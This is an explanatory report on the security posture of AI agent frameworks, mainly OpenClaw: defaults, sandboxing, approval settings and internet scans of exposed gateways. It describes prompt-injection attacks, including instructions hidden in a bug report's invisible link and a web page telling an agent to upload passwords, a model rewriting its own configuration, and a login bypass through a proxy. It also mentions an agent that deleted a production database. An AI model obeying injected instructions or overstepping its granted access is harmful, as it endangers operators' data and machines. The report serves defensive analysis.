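# Safe defaults, warnings and operator education for AI agents that call third-party models

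## What a deployment posture is and who sets it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and call other services. It repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the result until the task ends. Many agents come from one developer, call a model that another company serves over an API (an interface through which programs exchange data), and run on a machine that belongs to neither. The person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent is its operator. The agent's deployment posture is the set of operator settings that determine who can reach the agent and what the agent can reach.

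A bad posture can cause harm even when the software has no bugs. Developers can try to prevent this by shipping safer defaults, warning operators, documenting and teaching the safe set-up, or building in limits that apply whatever the model decides. All of these methods have a long track record in other kinds of software, but researchers have directly measured rather little about them for agents, which spread widely only in 2025 and 2026.

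### One request from start to finish

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are also frameworks, built for programmers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how a request moves through OpenClaw and similar agents. Suppose the operator messages the agent from a phone to ask what is filling up the disk on the computer at home.

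The message arrives at the gateway, the part of the framework that receives messages and checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The framework then assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, its stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model provider, the company that serves the model. The model picks the shell, the tool for giving typed commands to the operating system, and the provider returns a short structured reply with the tool's name and a command that would list folder sizes. Only then does the framework run the command on the operator's machine. It adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the provider. These steps repeat until the model produces a final answer or the framework reaches its step limit, and the gateway delivers the answer to the phone. Hermes Agent, a framework from Nous Research,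 works in much the same way.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and later the result, but never the code that runs in between. OpenAI's *Local shell*, the manual for a tool the company has since replaced, made the same point, telling developers that they were "fully in control of which commands actually run". The manual's sample program executes whatever command the model returns and comes with a warning to add safeguards before any production use.

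Sometimes, however, the provider runs the command, and then it also sets the limits around it. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and OpenAI now lets developers choose between containers (isolated environments for running a program) that it manages and a shell that they host.

Text from the operator, files and web pages all reaches the model in one stream. Pirch and colleagues point out that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions in that stream. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text that the model will treat as an instruction in material the agent reads. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they carried out at IBM Research on an assistant that fixes reported bugs in code repositories. They hid instructions in a bug report, inside a link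 with no visible text. A developer viewing the report in a browser saw blank space, but the assistant read the raw text. The testers could use such reports to run their own commands on the machine that hosted the assistant.

### The settings and the harm each prevents

| Setting | What it decides | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Listening address | Where the control interface accepts connections. Loopback (127.0.0.1) admits only programs on the same machine; 0.0.0.0 means every network interface | A stranger finding the interface and connecting to it |
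| Login | Whether a caller must present a password or secret token | Someone who reaches the interface taking control of the agent |
| Who may message the agent | Which accounts can set it to work through chat or email | A stranger giving orders through an ordinary chat app |
| Command approval | Whether a person must allow a command before it runs | A destructive command running before anyone has seen it |
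| Sandbox | Which files, processes and networks the agent's tools can touch, whatever the model decides | One bad command damaging the rest of the machine |
| Egress control | Which outside addresses the agent can contact | Private data leaving, or an attacker's code arriving |
| Stored credentials | Which keys and accounts the agent holds, and who can read them | A compromised agent giving access to mail, cloud or payment accounts |

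An agent is exposed when anyone on the public internet can reach its control interface, even if the interface requires a login. Even an agent that listens only on loopback and requires a long random token will take instructions from strangers if its chat account accepts messages from anyone, because the chat service delivers those messages to it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them.

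The remaining settings limit the damage once a bad instruction has got through. A container alone may not limit it much. Eykholt and colleagues also tested a chatbot-building platform that ran its tools in a container but did not restrict outgoing connections, and they obtained a command line inside the container. Stored credentials determine what else an attacker can reach from there. OpenClaw also stores session transcripts on the operator's disk, and its maintainers note that any process or user with access to those files can read them.

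One setting can also cancel another. OpenClaw's audit command checks for, among other things, a sandbox that is configured but switched off, and a restrictive tool profile that an individual agent's settings override. A single safe-looking setting in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence about the deployment's posture.

### Who controls what

The model provider sees little of the context around the requests it receives. Anthropic studied millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and reports that it cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session of agent activity. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action. A provider can train its model to ask when a task is ambiguous, as Anthropic says it does. But an ordinary API request does not show which address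 the operator's gateway listens on, and the provider cannot change that address.

The framework's author chooses the defaults, the settings that apply when the operator does nothing. Defaults matter because stricter settings can take expertise to use. Pirch and colleagues ran their tests on the recommended default settings wherever possible because, they reasoned, a typical user would deploy those and could not be expected to know the implications of the alternatives. They argue that agents should be secure by default, so that protections apply unless the operator removes them.

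Whoever packages the software can change the posture its author chose. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation listens on loopback, while the container images default to an exposed address, which the maintainers ask operators to pair with a login. Two operators who change no settings can therefore get different postures from the same code. NemoClaw, which Nvidia released in March 2026, tightens the posture by running unmodified OpenClaw in a restricted container and filtering its outgoing traffic. All 16 attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried worked on OpenClaw, and 11 worked on NemoClaw. A one-click installer could loosen or tighten the posture, since it can write the configuration before the operator has looked at it.

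The operator ultimately sets the deployment posture. OpenClaw's maintainers treat anyone who can edit the configuration as a trusted operator, so that person can change any restriction in the file. But operators often lack the information to set it well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, describes business products where the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. This can leave neither one taking responsibility. For example, the chatbot platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested had few restrictions because its developers assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production.

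OpenClaw had a flaw that let the model rewrite the posture, which complicates this division of control. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a security advisory from May, traces the flaw to a hand-maintained list of settings that the model must not change, which did not keep up as the configuration grew. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, reports that a model influenced by prompt injection, with access to the owner's gateway tool, could make lasting changes to how commands run or where credentials go.

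### Misconfiguration, flawed code and a model that oversteps

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system less protected than its use requires, as when an operator opens the gateway to the internet without a login. A flaw in the code defeats a protection even when the operator has set it correctly. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. A model can also act outside its instructions using access that the operator properly gave it. For example, an agent with permission to manage a mailbox might delete messages when asked only for a summary, even if the code has no bugs and the operator has configured everything correctly.

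Each cause needs a different remedy. Safer defaults can prevent misconfiguration, and a patch repairs a flaw in the code. If a model misuses legitimate access, correcting that behavior falls to whoever trains it, though narrower permissions or a sandbox can limit what it destroys.

Real cases are not always easy to classify, partly because whether a setting is a misconfiguration depends on how the agent is used. By default, an OpenClaw agent running without a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. This is harmless if one person owns all the agents, but it is a leak if the users do not trust each other. Pirch and colleagues extracted other users' session data from all four agents they tested, and they treat this as a missing protection in the design. OpenClaw's maintainers do not support sharing a gateway among people who distrust each other, and they close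 reports that assume this setup. Whether a tally counts the leak as a design flaw or an operator's mistake therefore depends on which view it adopts.

Prompt injection is also hard to classify. OpenClaw's maintainers do not count it as a vulnerability unless it comes with a bypass of a login, policy or sandbox. They write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The cause is misconfiguration if that person should never have been able to message the agent. But when the text comes from a web page that the operator asked the agent to read, the model has followed a stranger's instruction using access it was supposed to have.

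### Four levers on one scale

Defaults apply when operators change nothing. Warnings reach operators as they make a choice. Approval prompts, which let a person allow or refuse a single action, belong in the same category. Documentation and training are meant to prepare operators in advance. Containment means limits that the framework or its host enforces, such as a sandbox or egress control, without depending on anyone's judgement at the moment of the action.

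A rule of thumb makes these comparable:

**reduction in incidents ≈ coverage × effect where the protection is on**

Coverage is the share of deployments in which a protection is on, and effect is the share of incidents it prevents in those deployments. Suppose *N* deployments would each have *p* incidents a year without it. With coverage *c* and effect *e*, the unprotected deployments have (1 − *c*)*Np* incidents and the protected ones have *c*(1 − *e*)*Np*, for a total of *Np*(1 − *ce*). With invented figures, a sandbox that stops 90% of incidents but runs in 10% of deployments cuts the total by 9%, while one that stops 50% but runs in 90% of deployments cuts it by 45%.

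The rule assumes that protected and unprotected deployments faced the same risk beforehand, which is doubtful when operators choose for themselves. If the operators who switch on the sandbox are careful and already had half the incident rate of everyone else, the 9% shrinks to a little under 5%. This is less of a problem for a protective default, because it also covers careless operators. The effect also has to match the kind of incident, since a loopback address, for example, does nothing about an instruction hidden in an email.

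Five of the attacks by Pirch and colleagues were of the kind a sandbox should stop, such as collecting stored credentials or overwriting the agent's own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox switched on by default. None worked on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent whose sandbox the researchers had enabled. But Nanobot ships with that sandbox off, because it works only on Linux, so an operator who keeps the default settings is not protected by it. The results are good evidence that a sandbox can work, but they can't be used to estimate how many incidents one would prevent in the field, because five scripted attacks are not a sample of real incidents.

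On this account, containment provides the protection, while defaults, warnings and documentation mostly change how many deployments have it. A sandbox that is on from the start is both containment and a default, and a good warning may keep operators from switching it off. The difficult choice for a developer is whether to make containment optional and explain it well, or to turn it on for everyone and accept that some tasks will break. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for only 9 of its 30 agents. For seven of its 13 enterprise platforms, it records guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing or containment.

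### Why nobody has a good count of incidents

Turning the rule into an estimate requires knowing how many deployments exist, and no reliable figure is available. OpenClaw had about 366,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026, but a star only indicates interest, and people can install the software without leaving one. For the reasons above, providers cannot easily work out the number of deployments from API calls. The closest figure for coverage is Anthropic's estimate that 80% of tool calls on its public API come from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Because the estimate counts tool calls, it gives busy deployments more weight. It also covers only one provider and relies on classifications that Anthropic's own model made from partial context.

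Incidents are harder still to count because so much depends on voluntary disclosure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of its 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. It lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, but the other 22 may have had some that were never made public. Private operators probably have even less reason than developers to disclose an incident, such as an agent emptying a mailbox.

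Vulnerability databases are fuller, but they catalogue flaws in code, so they exclude an operator's open gateway or a prompt injection that the maintainers decline to treat as a vulnerability. Some operators may never learn what happened, because an attacker may be able to alter the logs. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested. Researchers therefore tend to measure harm indirectly, for example by counting gateways that answer on the public internet or attacks that succeed in a laboratory.

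## The settings that agents ship with

An agent's default settings are easier to establish than its incidents, because makers publish manuals and release notes. OpenClaw's public record is especially detailed. Its maintainers restrict access to a new installation fairly carefully, but they put few limits on what the agent can do once it has an instruction.

### OpenClaw before anyone changes it

OpenClaw's gateway listens on loopback by default on an ordinary computer. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, it listens on 0.0.0.0 if the operator leaves the setting out and the software detects that it is running in a container. It uses the wider address there because loopback inside a container admits only programs in that container, so an operator could not reach the gateway by forwarding a port from the host machine.

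The wider address alone does not expose the agent to the internet. The standalone image publishes no port, so who can reach the agent depends on how the operator runs the container. But Docker, a widely used container system, routes traffic to published ports through its own forwarding rules, so an operator who relies on the host's ordinary firewall rules may leave those ports unprotected.

The setup program also generates a login token, even for an agent on loopback, so other programs on the machine must present it too. The gateway rejects blank tokens and example values copied from the documentation. Anyone who obtains the token gets the operator's full powers, because OpenClaw has no narrower access for callers who log in with it.

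On most chat channels, OpenClaw replies to an unknown sender's direct message with a pairing code and ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. The code expires after an hour, and each channel can have only three pending requests at once. The agent responds only in group chats on an approved list, and usually only when someone mentions it. On a few workplace chat services, such as ClickClack, the agent instead trusts anyone who belongs to the workspace.

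The rules for outgoing messages are looser. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and other chat services, so it could send something it reads in a work chat to a personal one.

Command execution is even less restricted. By default, the agent runs commands on the host, the operator's own machine, without asking for approval. OpenClaw's maintainers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX is short for user experience). The sandbox that could limit those commands is off by default, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes it as optional. When it is off, tools run on the host. In the manual for version 2026.6.9, the maintainers acknowledge that the sandbox is imperfect but credit it with limiting access to files and processes "when the model does something dumb."

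The operator of a new laptop installation might ask the agent to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload the laptop's saved passwords. The loopback address, the token and the pairing code don't block this instruction, because the request to summarize the page came from the operator. If the model follows the instruction and has the command tool, the command runs without an approval prompt and with whatever access the agent's account has.

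The maintainers also publish a stricter configuration under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". The table compares it with the settings in a new installation.

| Setting | New installation | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Listening address | Loopback; every interface in a container | Loopback |
| Login | Generated token | Long random token |
| Direct messages from strangers | Pairing code on most channels | Pairing code |
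| Direct-message sessions | Separate for each sender after command-line setup; otherwise shared | Separate for each sender |
| Tools | Coding profile after local setup | Messaging profile, without command, file or automation tools |
| Commands on the host | Run without approval | Blocked |
| Sandbox | Off | No change |

The baseline doesn't change the sandbox setting because it removes most of the tools that would need a sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators that they are "in good shape" on the shipped defaults. That seems fair for the settings that control who can reach the agent, which are nearly the same in both columns, but it is much harder to defend for the command settings, which are opposite.

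The row on direct-message sessions also shows that a product can have more than one default. The value built into the program puts all direct messages into one shared session. The command-line setup writes the safer value into the configuration file unless the operator has already chosen one. An operator who writes the file by hand and leaves this setting out gets the shared session, and one person's conversation with the agent can draw on another's.

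### How those defaults moved in 2026

OpenClaw's best-documented change of default in 2026 was to the tool profile, the set of tools that the agent starts with. In the notes for version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw (2026) announced that new local installations would get the messaging profile and "no longer start with broad coding/system tools unless explicitly configured". New operators therefore had to change the configuration before the agent could edit files or run commands.

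CoClaw (2026), a third-party site about OpenClaw, dates the change to March 3. Within days, it argued that the change broke the product's basic promise to act as well as answer. The site now links to a troubleshooting page for agents that, after an update, can only chat. Its argument is one commentator's reading of public feedback, so it is weak evidence of how many operators objected.

In a later commit to the setup program, labelled *fix*, OpenClaw's maintainers dropped the stricter default and restored the coding profile. The label suggests that they had come to see the missing tools as a fault, though a commit label is weak evidence of their motives.

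Both changes applied to new configurations, and the later one preserved any profile already specified in the file. An operator who installed OpenClaw in February would have kept the broad tools throughout, while one who installed it in mid-March and never changed the profile may still have the narrow set. When a developer changes a default this way, the new setting spreads only as fast as people make new installations. The developer can also change existing configurations during an update, but that risks breaking set-ups that people rely on.

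Version 2026.3.2 also switched on ACP dispatch, which passes turns of a conversation to other agent programs. At the end of March, however, OpenClaw (2026) tightened the rules for installing plugins and skills, the add-ons that extend an agent, in version 2026.3.31. Installation now stops if the built-in scan fails or finds critically dangerous code, unless the operator explicitly overrides the block.

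Version 2026.4.20, by contrast, stopped a safety check from rejecting certain Python and Node scripts when the operator's settings allowed all commands without approval (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes call this mode "YOLO", from "you only live once", and the maintainers give its two settings as the product default. So the change also affected people who had never chosen a permissive mode. Because it changed the program's behavior rather than a starting value in the configuration file, it would have reached existing installations when they updated.

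In another release, OpenClaw stopped sandbox containers from joining another container's network by default, and stopped the agent's periodic "heartbeat" runs from sending direct messages. Version 2026.8.1 addressed permissions operators grant once and then forget. According to the release notes in OpenClaw's *Get started*, operators can now see the exact command a recurring automation has standing permission to run and how often it has used that permission. If they revoke the permission, the automation has to ask again next time.

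The two defaults that matter most after a prompt injection appear not to have changed over this period. In May, OpenClaw's maintainers described running host commands without approval as the product default, and the July edition of the same page still described it that way. The sandbox was also still opt-in in July.

### Open, closed, partial and tiered defaults

Other makers ship different defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public sources such as official documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. It classifies each default by what the system permits before the user configures anything.

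An open default permits every action the user hasn't blocked, and a closed default permits only the actions the user has allowed. A partial default permits common actions but blocks dangerous ones, often until a person approves them. A tiered default applies different rules at different layers. For example, on Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents, the customer's account permissions apply from the start, but a guardrail has no effect until the customer attaches it.

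The table shows seven of these systems. Everything in the OpenClaw row except the class comes from the project's own documentation from July to October 2026. The rest comes from the survey, and some of those values may be out of date because a maker can change a default with any release.

| Agent | Class | Approval | Sandbox and network | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Closed | Asks only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary | Sandbox on, with writing limited to the workspace; network off | April 2026 |
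| Gemini CLI (Google) | Closed | Asks before every action in its restricted mode, the default | Can use the operating system's sandbox or a container | April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Closed | Asks the user to trust each folder, and asks about individual commands | Launch options set which tools it can use | April 2026 |
| Claude Code | Partial | Asks before shell commands and file edits | Has a sandbox mode with a list of permitted network hosts | April 2026 |
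| Cursor | Partial | Edits files without asking; asks before shell commands | Has an operating-system sandbox for the agent | April 2026 |
| Aider | Open | Permits all actions | No sandbox | April 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Tiered | Runs commands on the host without asking | Sandbox off | July–October 2026 |

The classes are useful shorthand, but Codex and Gemini CLI both count as closed even though they protect users differently. By default, Codex contains the agent, letting it work freely inside an enforced boundary. Gemini CLI's restricted mode requires a person to approve or reject each action, so its protection depends on that person's decisions. Codex also fits the definition of closed only loosely, because from the start it can change files in the workspace without the user's permission.

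Wang and colleagues also mix defaults with modes that users choose. Their examples of open defaults include Cursor's Auto-Run and Copilot CLI's YOLO mode, both of which skip approvals, yet they place the two products' ordinary settings in the partial and closed classes. A count of open defaults should leave out modes like these because users have to turn them on.

Their label for OpenClaw is doubtful too. They call it tiered because, they say, it denies actions at the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox. That is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's own documentation, according to which the sandbox is off by default and host commands run without an approval prompt. Their source for OpenClaw is a security analysis from March 2026, when new installations briefly came without the broad tools, so timing may explain some of the mismatch. Going by the definitions alone, current OpenClaw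 looks closed or partial towards strangers and open towards any instruction that gets through.

Of the 21 systems in the survey, 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can access, and 15 can ask for approval while the agent runs. A system counts if it ships at least one such mechanism, even if it is off by default, so these figures don't show how many systems have the protections on for new users.

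### What a wider study of isolation can tell us

A larger sample has the same limitation. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed on March 23, 2026. Sixty-seven were open-source, and Wei studied the other three through public materials, including a leaked copy of Claude Code's source. AI agents helped find the relevant code, and human researchers checked the evidence before classifying it. People independently reviewed 15 of the projects and agreed with the initial classification on 94% of the fields.

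The study sorts projects by how strongly they separate the agent's commands from the rest of the machine.

| Isolation | Share of projects | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Commands run on the host with the agent's full privileges |
| Separate process | 45% | Commands run as a child process with basic resource limits |
| Container | 31% | Commands run in a container with controls on files and network |
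| WebAssembly | 7% | Code runs in a sandbox that grants specific capabilities |

The shares must be approximate, since no whole number of projects out of 70 comes to 45%. For many of the harms in this report, the "separate process" group is probably closer to no isolation than to a container. On most operating systems, a child process can read the same files as the program that started it unless something else prevents it. A resource limit might stop a command from using up the machine's memory, but not from copying a file of passwords.

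These figures describe what the software can do, not which protections are on in a new installation. For example, Wei labels the safety mechanisms of both OpenClaw and Claude Code "Enterprise", but a new OpenClaw installation runs commands outside any sandbox. If only 38% of the projects have container or WebAssembly isolation, at most 38% can have it on by default, and the true share is lower if others leave it off as OpenClaw does.

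The ceiling applies to projects, though, and is a poor guide to deployments, because one popular agent may have more users than dozens of small ones combined. The sample is also incomplete, because Wei found projects through keyword searches, references and manual review, and kept only those with a substantial amount of code.

Protections also tend to occur together. Every project with container isolation also had a policy engine, which checks actions against rules, compared with 23% of the projects without container isolation. An operator who picks an agent without a container is therefore likely to lack a policy engine too. 40% of the projects kept no log of security events, which would make it hard for their operators to work out afterwards what an agent had done.

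### Why makers leave settings open

OpenClaw's maintainers justify the no-approval default by saying they designed the product as a personal assistant with one trusted operator per gateway. On that assumption, an operator who answers an approval prompt is mostly confirming what they have just requested. Operators with other needs can tighten the setting.

This covers who gives the agent orders, but not what the agent reads. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge on their security page that even if only the operator can message the agent, web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions. They recommend running sensitive tools in a sandbox and using the strongest available model, since weaker ones are easier to hijack. But the sandbox is off by default, and an outdated model triggers only a soft warning. In May, the maintainers also advised operators to start with the smallest access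 that works and widen it as they gain confidence, yet the default settings give agents broad access to commands.

Usefulness is the stronger reason. People install an agent so that it will do things, and the March experiment with the messaging profile suggests what happens when it can't. Wang and colleagues judge closed defaults to be the safest but the most work to configure. A sandbox can also make an agent less useful. An agent that can see only the folders inside its container would be little help in finding out what is filling up the disk on a home computer.

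Still, usefulness is a clearer argument for letting an agent run commands than for giving those commands the operator's full access. Codex's default lets the agent work in the project folder without constant prompts and has it ask when it needs to go further. That suits programming, where most of the work happens in one folder. Under the same default, a household assistant that handles mail, calendars and files all over the machine would have to ask far more often. How much less useful a stricter default makes an agent depends on how many of its everyday tasks need access outside the sandbox, which probably differs a lot between these two kinds of agent.

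A sandbox may also fail to start because it needs container software that the operator has not installed or because, like Nanobot's, it runs only on Linux. According to the setup instructions of openskynet, apparently a derivative of OpenClaw, the operator has to request the sandbox. If its setup cannot finish, the script resets the sandbox mode to off so that a broken configuration does not remain. The agent then keeps working without the protection the operator requested.

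A program could stop instead, as OpenClaw already does in several places. A command that explicitly requests the sandbox fails if there isn't one, an add-on whose security scan breaks down does not install without an override, and the gateway will not listen beyond loopback without a login. The maintainers evidently accept some inconvenience to guard against strangers on the network and malicious plugins. It is not obvious why they should be more lenient with commands that a hostile web page may have prompted, unless stopping those commands would interrupt ordinary work much more often. It may well do so, which would be a reason for a partial default that still lets routine commands run.

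Incident records give only limited support to the case against open defaults. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to this kind of default, and their example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025. But they also trace that deletion to a sandbox whose overly broad settings gave the agent write access to live systems during development work, so the agent did have a sandbox, but it was misconfigured. We also can't tell from a list of public incidents how many agents with open defaults ran without trouble.

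Laboratory evidence is more direct but narrower. The sandbox-type attacks by Pirch and colleagues all worked on OpenClaw's default settings. But these results do not show how often operators encounter hostile instructions, and a maker would need to know that to weigh a stricter default against the tasks it would break.

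## Exposed agents and what caused the exposure

Internet scans provide much of the field evidence on badly configured agents. A scanning service such as Shodan connects to addresses across the internet and stores whatever each one sends back. Researchers can search the stored replies for signs of a particular program, such as the title of its control page. Several groups did this for OpenClaw in early 2026, and the published totals rose from hundreds to more than 135,000 in under three weeks. But most of those totals include both agents that a stranger could have taken over and agents that only replied to the scan.

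### The scans of January and February 2026

Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly made one of the first searches for exposed OpenClaw servers, when the software was still called Clawdbot (it was briefly renamed Moltbot before it became OpenClaw). Krebs on Security (2026) reports that he found hundreds. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, apparently describes the same work and dates it to January 25. The researcher read the credentials for connected applications from an agent's configuration file, then typed requests into the chat window and gained full control of the container the agent ran in. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case record, he had searched Shodan for the page title "Clawdbot Control".

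An X user called fmdz ran another early scan, which The Decoder reported in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. The threat-intelligence company Hunt.io published a much larger scan in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* on February 3, 2026.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a continuing scan whose public dashboard refreshes every 15 minutes. This probably explains why SiliconANGLE (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* report the same number of addresses from the scan, while the security vendor Penligent reports more. The largest total is in Constantinescu's (2026) article for the antivirus maker Bitdefender, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

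| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counts | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds; over 1,800 in one account | Control pages | Title search on Shodan | MITRE; HackingPassion, a security blog |
| Late January | 954 | Instances with an open gateway port | One person's scan | The Decoder |
| February 3 | About 17,500 | Control pages on any port | Title search for all three product names | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
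| February 9 | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 addresses | Internet-wide scan | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February 9 | 42,900 | Addresses | The same continuing scan | Penligent |
| February 12 | Over 135,000 | Instances | Not given | Constantinescu |

These rows do not show growth over time. SecurityScorecard found 1.4 instances per address, perhaps partly because one server can answer on several ports (the numbered entry points through which programs accept connections). A count of instances will therefore be higher than a count of servers, even within the same scan.

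The number of instances found also depends on which ports are searched. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 unless the operator changes it, but only 47% of the instances Hunt.io found were there, so a search of that port alone would have missed more than half of them. Even on the product's usual ports, the count depended on the signature used to identify it. Hunt.io got about 6,800 matches on the exact contents of the page and 8,260 on the headers the server sends with it.

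Some matches may not be agents. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) describe a decoy gateway they put online to attract attackers. A scanner may well count such a decoy as a real agent.

Part of the increase was probably real. SecurityScorecard quotes its head of threat intelligence, Jeremy Turner, as saying that exposure usually falls after a first scan as people install patches, but that OpenClaw's kept rising because more people were adopting it. Adoption alone is still a poor explanation for a jump from about 40,000 to 135,000 in three days. A running total that never removes dead instances would produce such a jump, and so would a looser signature for identifying instances.

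Telemetry from April gives another reason to doubt the highest figure, 135,000 exposed instances in February. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites project telemetry from that month for a total of more than 40,000 active instances. If both figures were accurate, there would have been about three times as many exposed instances in February as active ones in April. The telemetry may well miss many installations, but the 135,000 were probably not all separate, running agents either.

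### Reachable, vulnerable and open

A matching page title shows only that a scanner could load the control page. OpenClaw serves that page on the same port as the connection that carries commands, but the login protects the command connection, so a scanner can read the title even when it cannot send the agent commands.

HackingPassion's account of O'Reilly's search gives the most useful breakdown by login. Eight of the panels he found were completely open, so anyone could run commands, and 47 had a working login. The others, about 97% of the panels, fell somewhere in between, which is far too vague to support an estimate for the later scans. The fmdz scan is no more precise, as The Decoder reports only that "many" of the 954 had no login.

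Figures for vulnerable agents are also hard to compare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the deployments SecurityScorecard found were vulnerable, and that attackers could run their own code on 12,812 instances. But 12,812 is 32% of the instances, or 45% of the addresses, so the two figures must measure different things. SecurityScorecard itself gives 35.4%, which matches Penligent's 15,200 vulnerable addresses out of 42,900.

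If the 12,812 and 15,200 figures measure the same thing, the added addresses were less often vulnerable than the earlier ones. The scan's total rose by about 14,200 addresses and its vulnerable count by about 2,400, so only about one in six of the added addresses was vulnerable. This would be expected if most new users installed a recent, patched version. However, this is an inference from two press figures, and some of the older agents may have been patched in the meantime.

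Hunt.io treated all of its instances as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. It describes the flaw as a web address on the gateway that gives stored keys to anyone who requests them. MITRE instead describes a malicious link that makes the operator's browser connect to the local gateway and change its settings. Tenable, another security company, likewise describes an attack that combines two weaknesses to run code. If MITRE's description is right, even an agent that listened only on loopback was at risk, because the browser was on the same machine. A count of exposed gateways would then be a poor measure of how many agents the flaw affected.

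Evidence of actual break-ins is weaker still. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, according to SiliconANGLE. Three days later, Constantinescu wrote that tens of thousands were linked to breached infrastructure or known malicious addresses. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, so some of that history may belong to a previous customer. An earlier breach of a server also does not show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

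### Why strangers could get past the login

Fogel and Cohen traced two weaknesses through OpenClaw's dated code changes. The first was the default login mode. OpenClaw set the mode according to which credential it found in the gateway's settings, and if it found neither a token nor a password, it used a mode called "none", which accepted everyone. The maintainers removed both the fallback and the mode on January 26. OpenClaw's current manual mentions a "none" mode again, but the gateway now refuses traffic that comes through a proxy when the login is off.

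The second weakness affected operators who used a reverse proxy. This is a web server, such as nginx or Caddy, that receives visitors' requests and passes them to another program. Suppose that an operator runs a proxy and OpenClaw on the same rented server:

1. A stranger on the internet connects to the proxy.
2. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway, from the loopback address 127.0.0.1.
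3. The gateway checks the address of that second connection and finds that it is local.
4. It trusts the visitor automatically, as it would trust a program on the operator's own machine.

Even a gateway that listened only on loopback, as its maintainers recommend, could accept commands from anyone on the internet. O'Reilly reported the problem, and the maintainers changed the check for local connections on January 26. The gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it carries the headers that record a request's origin and comes from a proxy the operator has not listed as trusted. In the current version, a gateway with a token or password rejects such requests even when the proxy runs on the same machine, and the error message can name the setting the operator needs to fill in.

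Bitdefender called the proxy problem "a classic deployment misconfiguration", while Tenable lists it as a login bypass, separate from panels that users had left without a password. Tenable's description seems better, because these operators had published a web service in an ordinary way and the maintainers fixed the problem in the code. The missing login is a clearer case of an unsafe default, because it affected people who had left the setting alone.

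The fixes helped only operators who updated. Among the instances Hunt.io found on February 3, 69% still had "Clawdbot" in the page title and only 9% had "OpenClaw". Hunt.io took the software's three names for separate versions by different developers, but they are successive names for one product. Its figures therefore suggest that most of the agents were running releases from before or around the January fixes. They can't show how many agents lacked a login, since an operator could have set one at any time.

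### The dispute over the listening address

A missing login alone does not put an agent on the internet. Constantinescu attributes the exposure to OpenClaw listening on 0.0.0.0 by default. His article presents this alongside SecurityScorecard's findings, but SecurityScorecard itself blames deployment "without guardrails" and does not mention the address in its post. OpenClaw's maintainers, as described earlier, say the default is loopback except in containers.

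Their manual covers current releases, so it can't show what a release from January or February did, but the code history gives it some support. If an ordinary installation had listened on 0.0.0.0 in January, the maintainers would have had to change that later. Fogel and Cohen list seven security changes between January 13 and 26, and none of them alters the listening address. They also describe the gateway as designed for local use. However, their list ends before Constantinescu wrote, and it includes only changes they considered relevant to security.

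The ports that Hunt.io recorded are better evidence. Of its 17,470 instances, 30% answered on port 80 and 19% on port 443, the standard ports for websites. An agent started with its default settings would answer on port 18789. For it to answer on a website port, someone had to add a proxy or change the port. That could have been the operator or whoever prepared the installation. So even if Constantinescu is right about the default, the default can't fully explain the exposure of about half of these instances.

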